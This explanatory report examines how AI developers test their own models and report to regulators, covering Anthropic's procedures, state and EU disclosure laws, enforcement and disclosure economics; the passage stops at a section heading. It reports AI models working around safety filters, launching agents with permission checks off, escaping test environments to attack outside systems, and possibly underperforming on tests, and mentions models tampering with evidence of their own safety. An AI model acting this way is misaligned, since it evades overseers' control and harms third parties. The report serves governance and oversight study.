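# Incentives of AI developers who run their own safety evaluations and report to regulators

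## How AI developers test their own models and who receives the results

AI developers, the companies that train and release general-purpose AI models, test their own models before release. They test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and for dangerous behaviour, such as breaking out of a restricted computing environment. They report the results to their executives and boards, to regulators and to the public. These recipients know much less than the developer, which has what economists call private information, meaning knowledge about a model or its tests that the regulator cannot observe. The developer also earns money from release, while much of the possible harm would fall on people who are neither its owners nor its customers. Economists call such harm an externality, and a company that counts only its own costs will take less care to prevent it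 than the public would want.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published enough about its procedure for an outsider to follow one model from training to release. On 1 September 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use. Mythos has looser safeguards in fields such as biology, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Developers publish a model's safety results in a system card, usually at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair runs to more than 200 pages.

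### From training to release

Anthropic saves snapshots of a model during training and evaluates several of them before it assesses the version it plans to release. Its own staff ran most of the evaluations. Outside groups ran some and helped build others.

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. In one example from the card, Mythos 5.1 did two long virology tasks, each requiring it to design a complete process for acquiring a pathogen. It scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as the score worth noting. In other evaluations, human experts worked with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated it 0.

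Scores like these depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and readers can't detect this from the score alone. For example, a model that refuses dangerous requests will fail a weapons test even if it has the skill. Anthropic therefore ran several of the biology tests on an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, without the usual safeguards against harmful requests. Even that version sometimes refused or underperformed, though Anthropic judged the effect too small to change its conclusions.

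Developers then compare the results with a risk threshold, a level of capability or risk at which their own policy, or a law, calls for added safeguards or a halt. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known kinds of weapons. It reaches CB-2 when it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities but concludes that it falls short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take expertise to catch.

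No single score settles the CB-2 question, so someone had to weigh mixed evidence. In one exercise, teams of biologists and AI specialists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that generalists with the model largely closed the gap, but notes that specialists still spotted technical flaws that the model missed. The exercise had only five teams and a defensive task, so it could not have settled the question either way.

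Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), staff experts assess the risks of the company's released models and some internal ones, and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. After they decide, the report and the internal criticism go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a formal role in the company's governance. The board and the Trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the risk anyway. The Trust's independence is limited because, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, the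 founders and employees together can overrule it.

At least 200 Anthropic employees see the company's full Risk Report, and the public gets a redacted version. Anthropic must arrange an outside review whenever its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, though that review may be private. Otherwise, outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic deems the public version significantly redacted. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes "highly capable" as a very high bar. Each system card updates the latest Risk Report for one new model. For regulators, Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework that sets out how it meets its obligations under the Californian and European rules.

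Before a finding leaves Anthropic, the company's own experts have written it up and the two executives who decide on deployment have accepted the write-up. This policy is voluntary and applies only to Anthropic, and other developers may arrange the process differently.

### What only the developer knows

A system card covers only the tests that the developer chose to describe. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or reveals whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Readers cannot know about a test that the developer ran but never mentioned. Elicitation is nearly as hard to assess, because developers seldom publish the number of attempts, the tools and the weeks of specialist work behind a score.

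Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers unreleased models and refers to one of them only as "Model 2". Under the company's policy, a Risk Report has to cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks significantly beyond those of models in an earlier report. A separate 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis also starts only when Anthropic itself makes a determination of this kind.

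Developers can also learn how a model behaves by monitoring its use inside the company. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases of the model working around safety filters, and very rare cases of it launching helper agents with permission checks switched off. The company puts these at fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, a figure outsiders cannot recompute without the logs.

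*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists the information governments would need to close their information gap with developers. Very little of it is visible in a finished product. The list includes plans for upcoming training runs, the results of internal tests, near misses, and occasions when a company's safeguards failed or its staff did not apply them.

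### Five choices

Private information leaves the developer room to choose, and incentives can act through five choices in particular.

- Whether to test: Anthropic reserves the right to skip laborious methods, such as trials of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, for models that do not advance the frontier.
- How hard to elicit: some of the company's 2024 evaluations, as Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes, lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step.
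- Which results to report: Anthropic plans to leave a test of evading DNA-synthesis screening out of future system cards, because it doubts that the scores reveal whether the designs would work in a laboratory.
- How to interpret them: a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for a threshold on harmful manipulation, and Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, on the grounds that the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets.
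- When to report: Google disclosed in September 2026 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, and did so after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Each of these has a reasonable explanation, and most of the explanations may well be true, but a developer with something to hide could offer the same ones.

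Developers can also change the thresholds they use to interpret test results. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its CB-2 threshold, replacing a standard based on significantly helping people who want to build novel weapons with one based on replacing scarce experts. The company says the new wording tracks the danger better. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi, a persistent critic of the policy, replies that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross and that the system card at the time was wrong to call the change a clarification. On the text alone, the critic has the stronger argument, because a model can help a weapons team a good deal without replacing its best specialist. That does not settle whether the old wording was a worse guide to danger. Anthropic publishes every version, so anyone can compare them, but outsiders cannot tell what test results the drafters had when they made the change.

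Developers sometimes revise a safety judgement to their own disadvantage. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still relied on an assessment of "very low" risk from models acting against their developer's intentions. The September card raised the rating to "low", but only after incidents in cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's models had become public. Anthropic attributed the change to uncertainty following recent disclosures about the models' conduct in those tests.

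### Motives on both sides

Revenue is the most obvious reason for a developer to want a quick test and a good result. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It has also agreed to pay one computing supplier, SpaceXAI, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, or more than $4 billion over six weeks. Those fees are due whether or not a new model is ready, although Anthropic can still earn money from older models in the meantime. Customers pay by use while many of the company's costs are fixed, so slow growth could strain its cash, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

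Competition adds to the pressure. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be right, but if every developer reasons this way, none will stop. Anthropic also faces pressure from investors, who paid $81 billion for its shares at its stock-market debut in November 2026. The value of those shares depends on the technology's continued spread.

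Liability and reputation also give developers reasons to prevent harm. Anthropic told investors that people could sue it over harm from its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company does not fully control its own reputation. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that a serious incident at any developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) add in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that a good reputation for safety probably helps a developer attract customers and talented staff.

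Staff can act as a check on the developer. Anthropic's policy lets employees report breaches anonymously and bars contract terms that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. KTVU reported that concerns from OpenAI researchers led the company to halt the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026. Developers are also often the heaviest users of their own models, so they are among the first to be harmed if they misjudge a dangerous one. Anthropic's policy describes the danger that a model working inside an AI company could tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence that staff use to judge their safety.

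These motives matter, but the externality limits them. Through lawsuits and lost customers, the company would bear only part of the harm that a weapon or a large cyberattack would do to strangers.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to strengthen security and other safeguards. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in general release, whereas Mathur makes the narrower claim that the company postponed the next model's initial training from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company's shares were up 8% around the time of the news, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, though it is hard to infer the cause of a single movement in a newly listed share.

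### Concealment, optimism and honest error

A safety report can mislead because of deliberate concealment, optimism or honest error. In deliberate concealment, someone knows of a result that would change the reader's decision and hides or alters it. In optimism, staff believe the favourable reading, perhaps because so much depends on it. Honest error requires no motive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 misstated which public puzzles from a reasoning benchmark were used to train the model, and the company corrected it in November 2025. The benchmark has little to do with danger, and the reported scores came from puzzles outside the training data.

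The weak elicitation in 2024 also looks like an error. Anthropic found the lapse in a review of its own conduct, published it and began tracking such gaps. But Anthropic itself also judged the resulting risk to be low. A busy team has less reason to recheck its work when an error makes a model look safe than when it makes the model look dangerous, so incentives can influence honest people without anyone deciding to mislead.

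Outsiders can find it hard to tell why a developer describes a test result as it does. In one disputed case, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its models' break-ins during tests were best explained by a misconfigured test set-up, not by misaligned goals. The company later retreated from that statement, according to a critic's list of grievances reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic might have written the letter because its first reading of the evidence was hopeful, or because it wanted to play the matter down. A developer's reasons for not publishing are just as unclear. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies may leave safety research unpublished to keep it from competitors or foreign governments, or because nobody wants to write the paper.

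### Why regulators rely on developers

A regulator might prefer to run the tests itself, but access is the first obstacle. The developer holds the model's internal files, the snapshots and the version without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want much more outside scrutiny, but they accept that many of the relevant details should stay confidential. Some other industries do give regulators access. Kolt and colleagues, for example, cite aviation, where regulators can carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology.

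Legal access alone would not give regulators the expertise they need. Kolt and colleagues want the government bodies that receive safety information to combine technical competence, secure handling of secrets, legal authority and independence, which they think no government has yet managed. They note that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act made no provision for foundation models, the broad class that includes the models behind chatbots. Developers also have an advantage in computing power, since thorough testing requires running several snapshots of a large model many times, and they already have the machines.

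Speed may be the developers' hardest advantage for outside evaluators to match. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change so often. According to CBS News, Anthropic has told investors that new models could develop too quickly for the company itself to evaluate and safeguard them. An agency that had to ask for access first would have even less time.

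## What the law requires developers to report, and by when

Lawmakers have mostly dealt with the regulator's lack of access, expertise and time by making developers report more. California, New York and the European Union have passed such laws, but only the EU's lets the regulator test models itself. The major American developers have also signed a non-binding accord with the White House.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version of the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, brought it closer to California's law but kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Both laws could still face a federal challenge. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that seeks a single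 national policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

The EU AI Act's rules for new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's duties are broad, and the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers one way to meet them. Its Safety and Security chapter sets out the duties for the riskiest models.

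Both state laws apply to a "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties under SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definitions. In Europe, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer that signs the Code sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, before putting a model on the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the Code's deadlines for reporting incidents.

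| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who has to comply | Frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones | Frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
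| What the developer must report | Its safety framework; summaries of risk assessments for each new model; summaries of risk from internal use; critical safety incidents | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts every two years | Its safety framework; a Model Report on risks and safeguards; serious incidents |
| To whom | The public (framework and release report); the Office of Emergency Services (internal use and incidents) | The public (framework and release report); a new office in the Department of Financial Services (internal use and incidents) | The AI Office |
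| Before or after release | Release report before or at release; internal-use summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The same, but the office must agree to any other schedule | Model Report before release |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity; updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
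| Penalty for false or missing statements | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, for large developers only | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| May the regulator test the model itself? | No | No | Yes |

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents in both states and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but these penalties do not apply to them.

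### What the laws leave to the developer

Neither state law lists required tests. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses dangerous capabilities and follow it, so it only has to run the tests it has promised. If the framework lets the developer skip laborious trials for some models, as Anthropic's own policy does, the developer can lawfully skip them. New York's wording is slightly stricter: its frameworks must describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" each risk, while California's must describe how it "approaches" each one. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) lists this change among the concessions legislators won. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act goes further than either state law, requiring developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the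 model misbehave.

The state laws set no standard for elicitation either. A developer could test a model with one attempt per question, publish an accurate summary of the low score, and still comply. Signatories to the EU Code commit to state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what a realistic misuser could achieve. That rule is much better as written, but a regulator would need to see much of the testing to tell whether a developer had met it.

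Both states require summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments that a large developer carries out under its framework, along with the results. The duty does not cover exploratory tests outside the framework, and developers have plenty of room to choose what a summary includes. Omitting a bad result might still break the rule against materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but somebody would have to discover the omission before the rule could be enforced. The EU's Model Report gives the regulator more information, because it covers how the developer identified, analysed and reduced the risks.

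All three leave most of the interpretation to the developer. The state laws set no thresholds and instead require each developer to describe its own in a framework. A developer may change its thresholds, but if the change is material, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. If Anthropic's threshold for biological and chemical weapons had been in such a framework when the company rewrote it, these laws would have required an explanation but would not have blocked the change.

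The laws most affect when developers report. In California, a developer must now publish a frontier model's safety results before or at deployment, not weeks later. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so a company can use a model internally for months before that duty applies.

California developers must report an incident within 15 days of "discovering" it, but SB 53 does not define "discovering". Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to define it themselves. New York partly closes this gap by also starting its 72-hour deadline when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A developer there cannot delay the report simply by putting off a formal conclusion. In November 2026, an expert panel convened by California Governor Gavin Newsom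 recommended a 48-hour deadline, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

A shorter deadline would make no difference to an event that falls outside the legal definition of an incident. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53's definition as covering only deaths, injuries and the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". The text is slightly wider. A developer must report

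- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or their alteration or theft, if this causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, meaning one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

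In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. There are no reports that anyone was hurt, so the attack would probably count only under the deception category. A lawyer could dispute whether getting around a network restriction was "deceptive" and whether it showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely. The developer makes the first judgement on both questions. New York copied the four categories, so its shorter deadline does not solve this problem.

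The EU Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, according to BCLP, so a break-in without casualties could more easily qualify. Signatories must also look for incidents in outside sources such as news reports, and their reports must cover the chain of events and the root cause. California's form requires only the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use. But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, which gives developers some leeway in Europe too.

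### Frameworks, redactions and internal use

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they write, and they risk a penalty if they don't. Before the law, following a framework was voluntary, and a developer that ignored its own mainly risked embarrassment. The dispute over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 concerned the duty to follow a framework.

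It also gives the developer a reason to promise less. A company that commits to five difficult tests can break the law by running only four, but a violation is much harder to show if the company promised only "appropriate testing." Keeping the legal framework separate from a broader safety policy, as Anthropic does, may further reduce a developer's legal risk, because the duty to comply covers the framework. The rule on misleading statements still covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, including in the broader policy. New York requires detail, which discourages vague promises, but its regulator will have to decide how much is enough.

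To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, developers may redact parts of the documents they publish. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Some redaction is sensible, because instructions for getting round a safeguard should not be published. But the developer decides what is necessary, and neither state law requires it to send the regulator the full version routinely. The record would be useful mainly to an attorney general who already had reason to ask for it. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the November panel proposed that licensed outside verifiers give California's regulators their unredacted findings, but the panel's proposals have no legal force without new legislation.

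A company's most capable model may be one that only its staff can use. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. This gives the state information the public never had, including about models that may never be released. But the developer both designs the assessment and writes the summary. California also lets developers replace the quarterly schedule with another reasonable one by notifying the office in writing, while New York's office has to agree to the change. The EU Code's incident duties apply throughout a model's life, including before it goes on sale, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

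Both states exempt internal-use summaries and incident reports from public-records requests, so the public does not see them. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised incident totals every year from 2027, and New York's office must do so from 2028. Secrecy may encourage franker reports, but it also prevents researchers and journalists who know about an incident from checking whether the company reported it.

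### Whistleblowers

An employee can tell a regulator about a weak test or a missing result even if everyone above them approved the report. SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for speaking up, or use a contract to prevent it, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's reporting rules.

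The protection applies when they tell the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who has the power to investigate. SB 53 adds no protection for going to the press or to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developer's own reports. California's general whistleblower statute may cover some disclosures that SB 53 does not.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send the person who used it a monthly update and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses a director, that director does not receive it. In court, the employee must show only that whistleblowing probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation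 while the case continues, and can make it pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

These are strong protections for the people they cover. The definition fits an engineer who runs bioweapons tests, but perhaps not a salesperson who learns that the company delayed a finding until after a launch. The November panel recommended extending protection to contractors and former employees. The general statute protects other staff who report legal violations, but much of what goes wrong in testing may not be a violation. If an evaluator believes the company spent too little effort on elicitation, and the company promised more in its framework, the evaluator can report a breach. If the company made no such promise, the evaluator needs good reason to believe that the shortcut creates a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, which is hard to establish because nobody ran the better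 test. A vague framework therefore weakens whistleblower protection as well as the developer's duties.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of that Act.

### Is disclosure worth having?

Disclosure laws are easy to comply with, at least for companies that already publish safety results. Both states accept a system card as the release report if it contains the required information. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. On this view, the law mostly brings weaker reporters up to a standard that others already meet, and it spares smaller companies most of the work.

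Lawmakers can also learn from the reports before they commit to technical rules that might soon be outdated. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's main definitions every year, and New York's new office can require further reporting by regulation. Anthropic made a similar argument when it endorsed SB 53. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the company praised the law for following a "trust but verify" approach through disclosure rather than prescriptive technical requirements. However, SB 53 gives no state body the power to verify the results by running a test.

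Liability for false statements is probably the best argument for these laws. A developer that knows a model has crossed a threshold but publishes a claim that it has not now faces a penalty. Statements made in good faith do not break the rule if they were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception is fair to honest staff, and it means the rule deters deliberate concealment much more than optimism or error.

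The penalties are also small. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes. New York's legislature originally wanted penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The EU's 3% would come to roughly $490 million on that half-year's revenue alone. But developers may worry more about the other consequences of a false statement, which can include discovery in court, bad press and angry customers.

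SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave developers less freedom than before to choose when they report or to make false statements, but the laws barely touch how developers elicit a model's capabilities or interpret the results. Critics can therefore object that a company could obey every rule and reveal very little about its model's risks. It could write a modest framework, run the few tests it promised and file its summaries on time, and the state would still have no way to tell a safe model from a poorly tested one.

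Newsom seems to accept part of it. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that he used a September 2026 order to seek advice on having outsiders verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that, so far, the auditing laws he signed that month do not require any developer to get an audit. Illinois has its own law on the subject, SB 315.

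State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law, which had been in force for about a month. More evidence is available now, but California has not yet had to publish its first incident totals.

### Enforcement so far

California's most prominent action against a developer relies on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September 2026 and sued the company on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. The caption of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not SB 53. The state seeks penalties of only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but it also wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct and make it give up profits. SB 53's enforcement section provides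 only for penalties, of up to $1 million.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap suggests that an investigation brought out more than OpenAI's public disclosures had, but it does not show that OpenAI hid serious attacks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the figure refers to cases the company reported, not to separately confirmed cyberattacks, and that some may have been minor. Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI filed any of the incidents under SB 53, or whether the law required it to.

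Even a subpoena may not get a state all the information it requests. California alleges that OpenAI responded with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also told the Associated Press, for *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and would keep sharing information with the state. No court has ruled on the allegations.

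The European Commission sent out requests for information in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers began. It can use such requests to ask about tests that a developer left out of its Model Report, and it can fine the developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Receiving a request does not mean that a developer has broken the law. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

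## Theory: what a developer discloses, and whether it tests at all

A disclosure law would be unnecessary if developers published all their results anyway. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, argued that a sensible buyer reads a well-informed seller's silence as bad news, so every such seller except the worst is better off disclosing. Economists call this argument unraveling, and much of the later theory is about when it fails.

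### Unraveling, step by step

Suppose every developer has tested its model and has a safety score. The scores are spread evenly from 0, the most dangerous, to 1, the safest. A developer can publish its score or stay silent, but it cannot lie. The regulator credits a developer that publishes with its actual score. Because the regulator cannot see unpublished scores, it credits each silent developer with the average score of all silent developers. Every developer wants as much credit as possible.

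1. If all of them stay silent, each gets a credit of 0.5. Every developer with a score above 0.5 would do better by publishing, so it publishes.
2. The developers who are still silent have scores between 0 and 0.5, and their average is 0.25. Those above 0.25 now publish.
3. The average of the rest falls to 0.125, and those above 0.125 publish too.

This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing.

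Milgrom reaches the same result without arguing round by round. A developer can always prove its exact score, so it never has to accept less credit than it deserves. A regulator who reasons correctly gives the right credit on average. Since no developer gets too little credit and the average is right, none can get too much.

Vague statements don't help the seller either. In Grossman's example, a box can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller labels it "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. By the same logic, if a developer says only that its model scored below a danger threshold, the regulator should assume it scored just below.

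In Grossman's model, a duty to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying if buyers can easily check a seller's statements, know that the seller has the information, and draw the right conclusion from silence. California's SB 53 contains both kinds of rule, so an opponent of its reporting duties could cite this result, but its conditions often don't hold for AI developers.

When quality is too hard to describe or check, Grossman's seller can offer a warranty against breakdown instead, and buyers will distrust a seller who offers less than full cover. A developer could similarly promise to pay for any harm its model causes. That might work for ordinary damage, but no developer could pay for a catastrophe, so the promise would be worth little in the cases that matter most.

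### When the regulator cannot tell whether a test took place

Unraveling requires the regulator to know that a silent developer is hiding something. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied managers who may or may not have received information, where investors cannot tell which. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and look like one with no news. Developers can do the same, because outsiders rarely know whether a developer ran a particular test, and it is hard to prove that a developer didn't run it.

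Suppose that in the example only a share *q* of developers have a score. The rest never ran the test, and their models are no better or worse on average. Developers still publish good scores and withhold bad ones, so some cutoff, *t*, must separate the two.

The silent group is now a mixture. A share 1 − *q* of all developers have no score, and their models would average 0.5. A share *q* × *t* are hiding a score below the cutoff, and these average *t*/2. The regulator credits everyone in the group with the overall average:

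credit for silence = [0.5(1 − *q*) + *qt*²/2] ÷ [(1 − *q*) + *qt*]

A developer exactly at the cutoff does equally well by publishing or by staying silent, so this credit must equal *t*. Solving for *t* gives:

*t* = √(1 − *q*) ÷ [1 + √(1 − *q*)]

| Developers who hold a score | Cutoff, and credit for silence | Silent developers who are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
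| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

If half of developers hold a score, those scoring below about 0.41 withhold their results. If nine in ten do, the cutoff falls to about 0.24, and the regulator assigns that score to every developer that reports nothing. A developer with the worst possible score therefore gets 0.24, as does an honest developer that never ran the test and deserves 0.5. The regulator's estimate is right on average for the silent group, but it cannot tell the members apart.

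The cutoff also suggests that an omission should worry readers more when the test is common. If every leading developer runs a standard virology test, *q* is close to 1, and a system card that leaves it out should look very bad. Most developers may never have run a new or unusual test, so a developer can leave out a bad result without raising much suspicion.

Reputation may reduce the problem for developers that release models often. In an interview with Kellogg Insight, a business-school magazine, Dye said that managers can build a reputation for being forthcoming by lowering their cutoff and publishing some results they would otherwise hide. They still withhold the worst ones, so a few unflattering admissions don't prove that a developer has published everything.

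### Costly disclosure and inattentive readers

Developers may also stay silent because publishing a result could do harm, even when everyone knows they have one. A detailed account of a biology test could help rivals or people who want to build weapons. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, studied information whose release can lower a firm's future earnings and concluded that managers would disclose selectively.

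In the earlier case where every developer has a score, publishing might also do the developer harm equivalent to losing 0.1 in credit. A developer whose score is at the cutoff, *t*, would then get *t* − 0.1 by publishing and *t*/2 by staying silent. These are equal at the cutoff, so *t* is 0.2. Developers below that point stay silent, and the regulator credits them with 0.1. Silence is still a sign of a low score, but developers also stay silent to avoid the harm from publishing. Redactions are therefore hard to interpret, because a developer with a real security concern and one with an embarrassing score would both say that publication is dangerous.

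Some readers also don't infer from a developer's silence that its score is low, as unraveling requires. If a fifth of a developer's audience assumes every silent company scores 0.5 and the rest reason correctly, developers with scores below about 0.17 will stay silent, even though publishing is free. If half the audience makes that assumption, the cutoff rises to 0.33. Economists have studied the size of this group in laboratory experiments.

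Milgrom considers a reader who is more careful but has too little time. In his model, a seller has several pieces of data, but the buyer can take in only some of them, so the seller reports the most favourable ones. If a developer has run ten tests and the regulator has time for three, the developer will report the three best results. The regulator should then assume that the other seven are no better than the worst of those three.

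The regulator isn't fooled, but it learns much less than it would from all ten. An official who receives only a short summary of a developer's assessments is in a similar position. Milgrom's buyer knows how many pieces of data exist, but a regulator may not know whether three good results came from three tests or thirty. This matters even more when a developer can repeat a test without reporting it.

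### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

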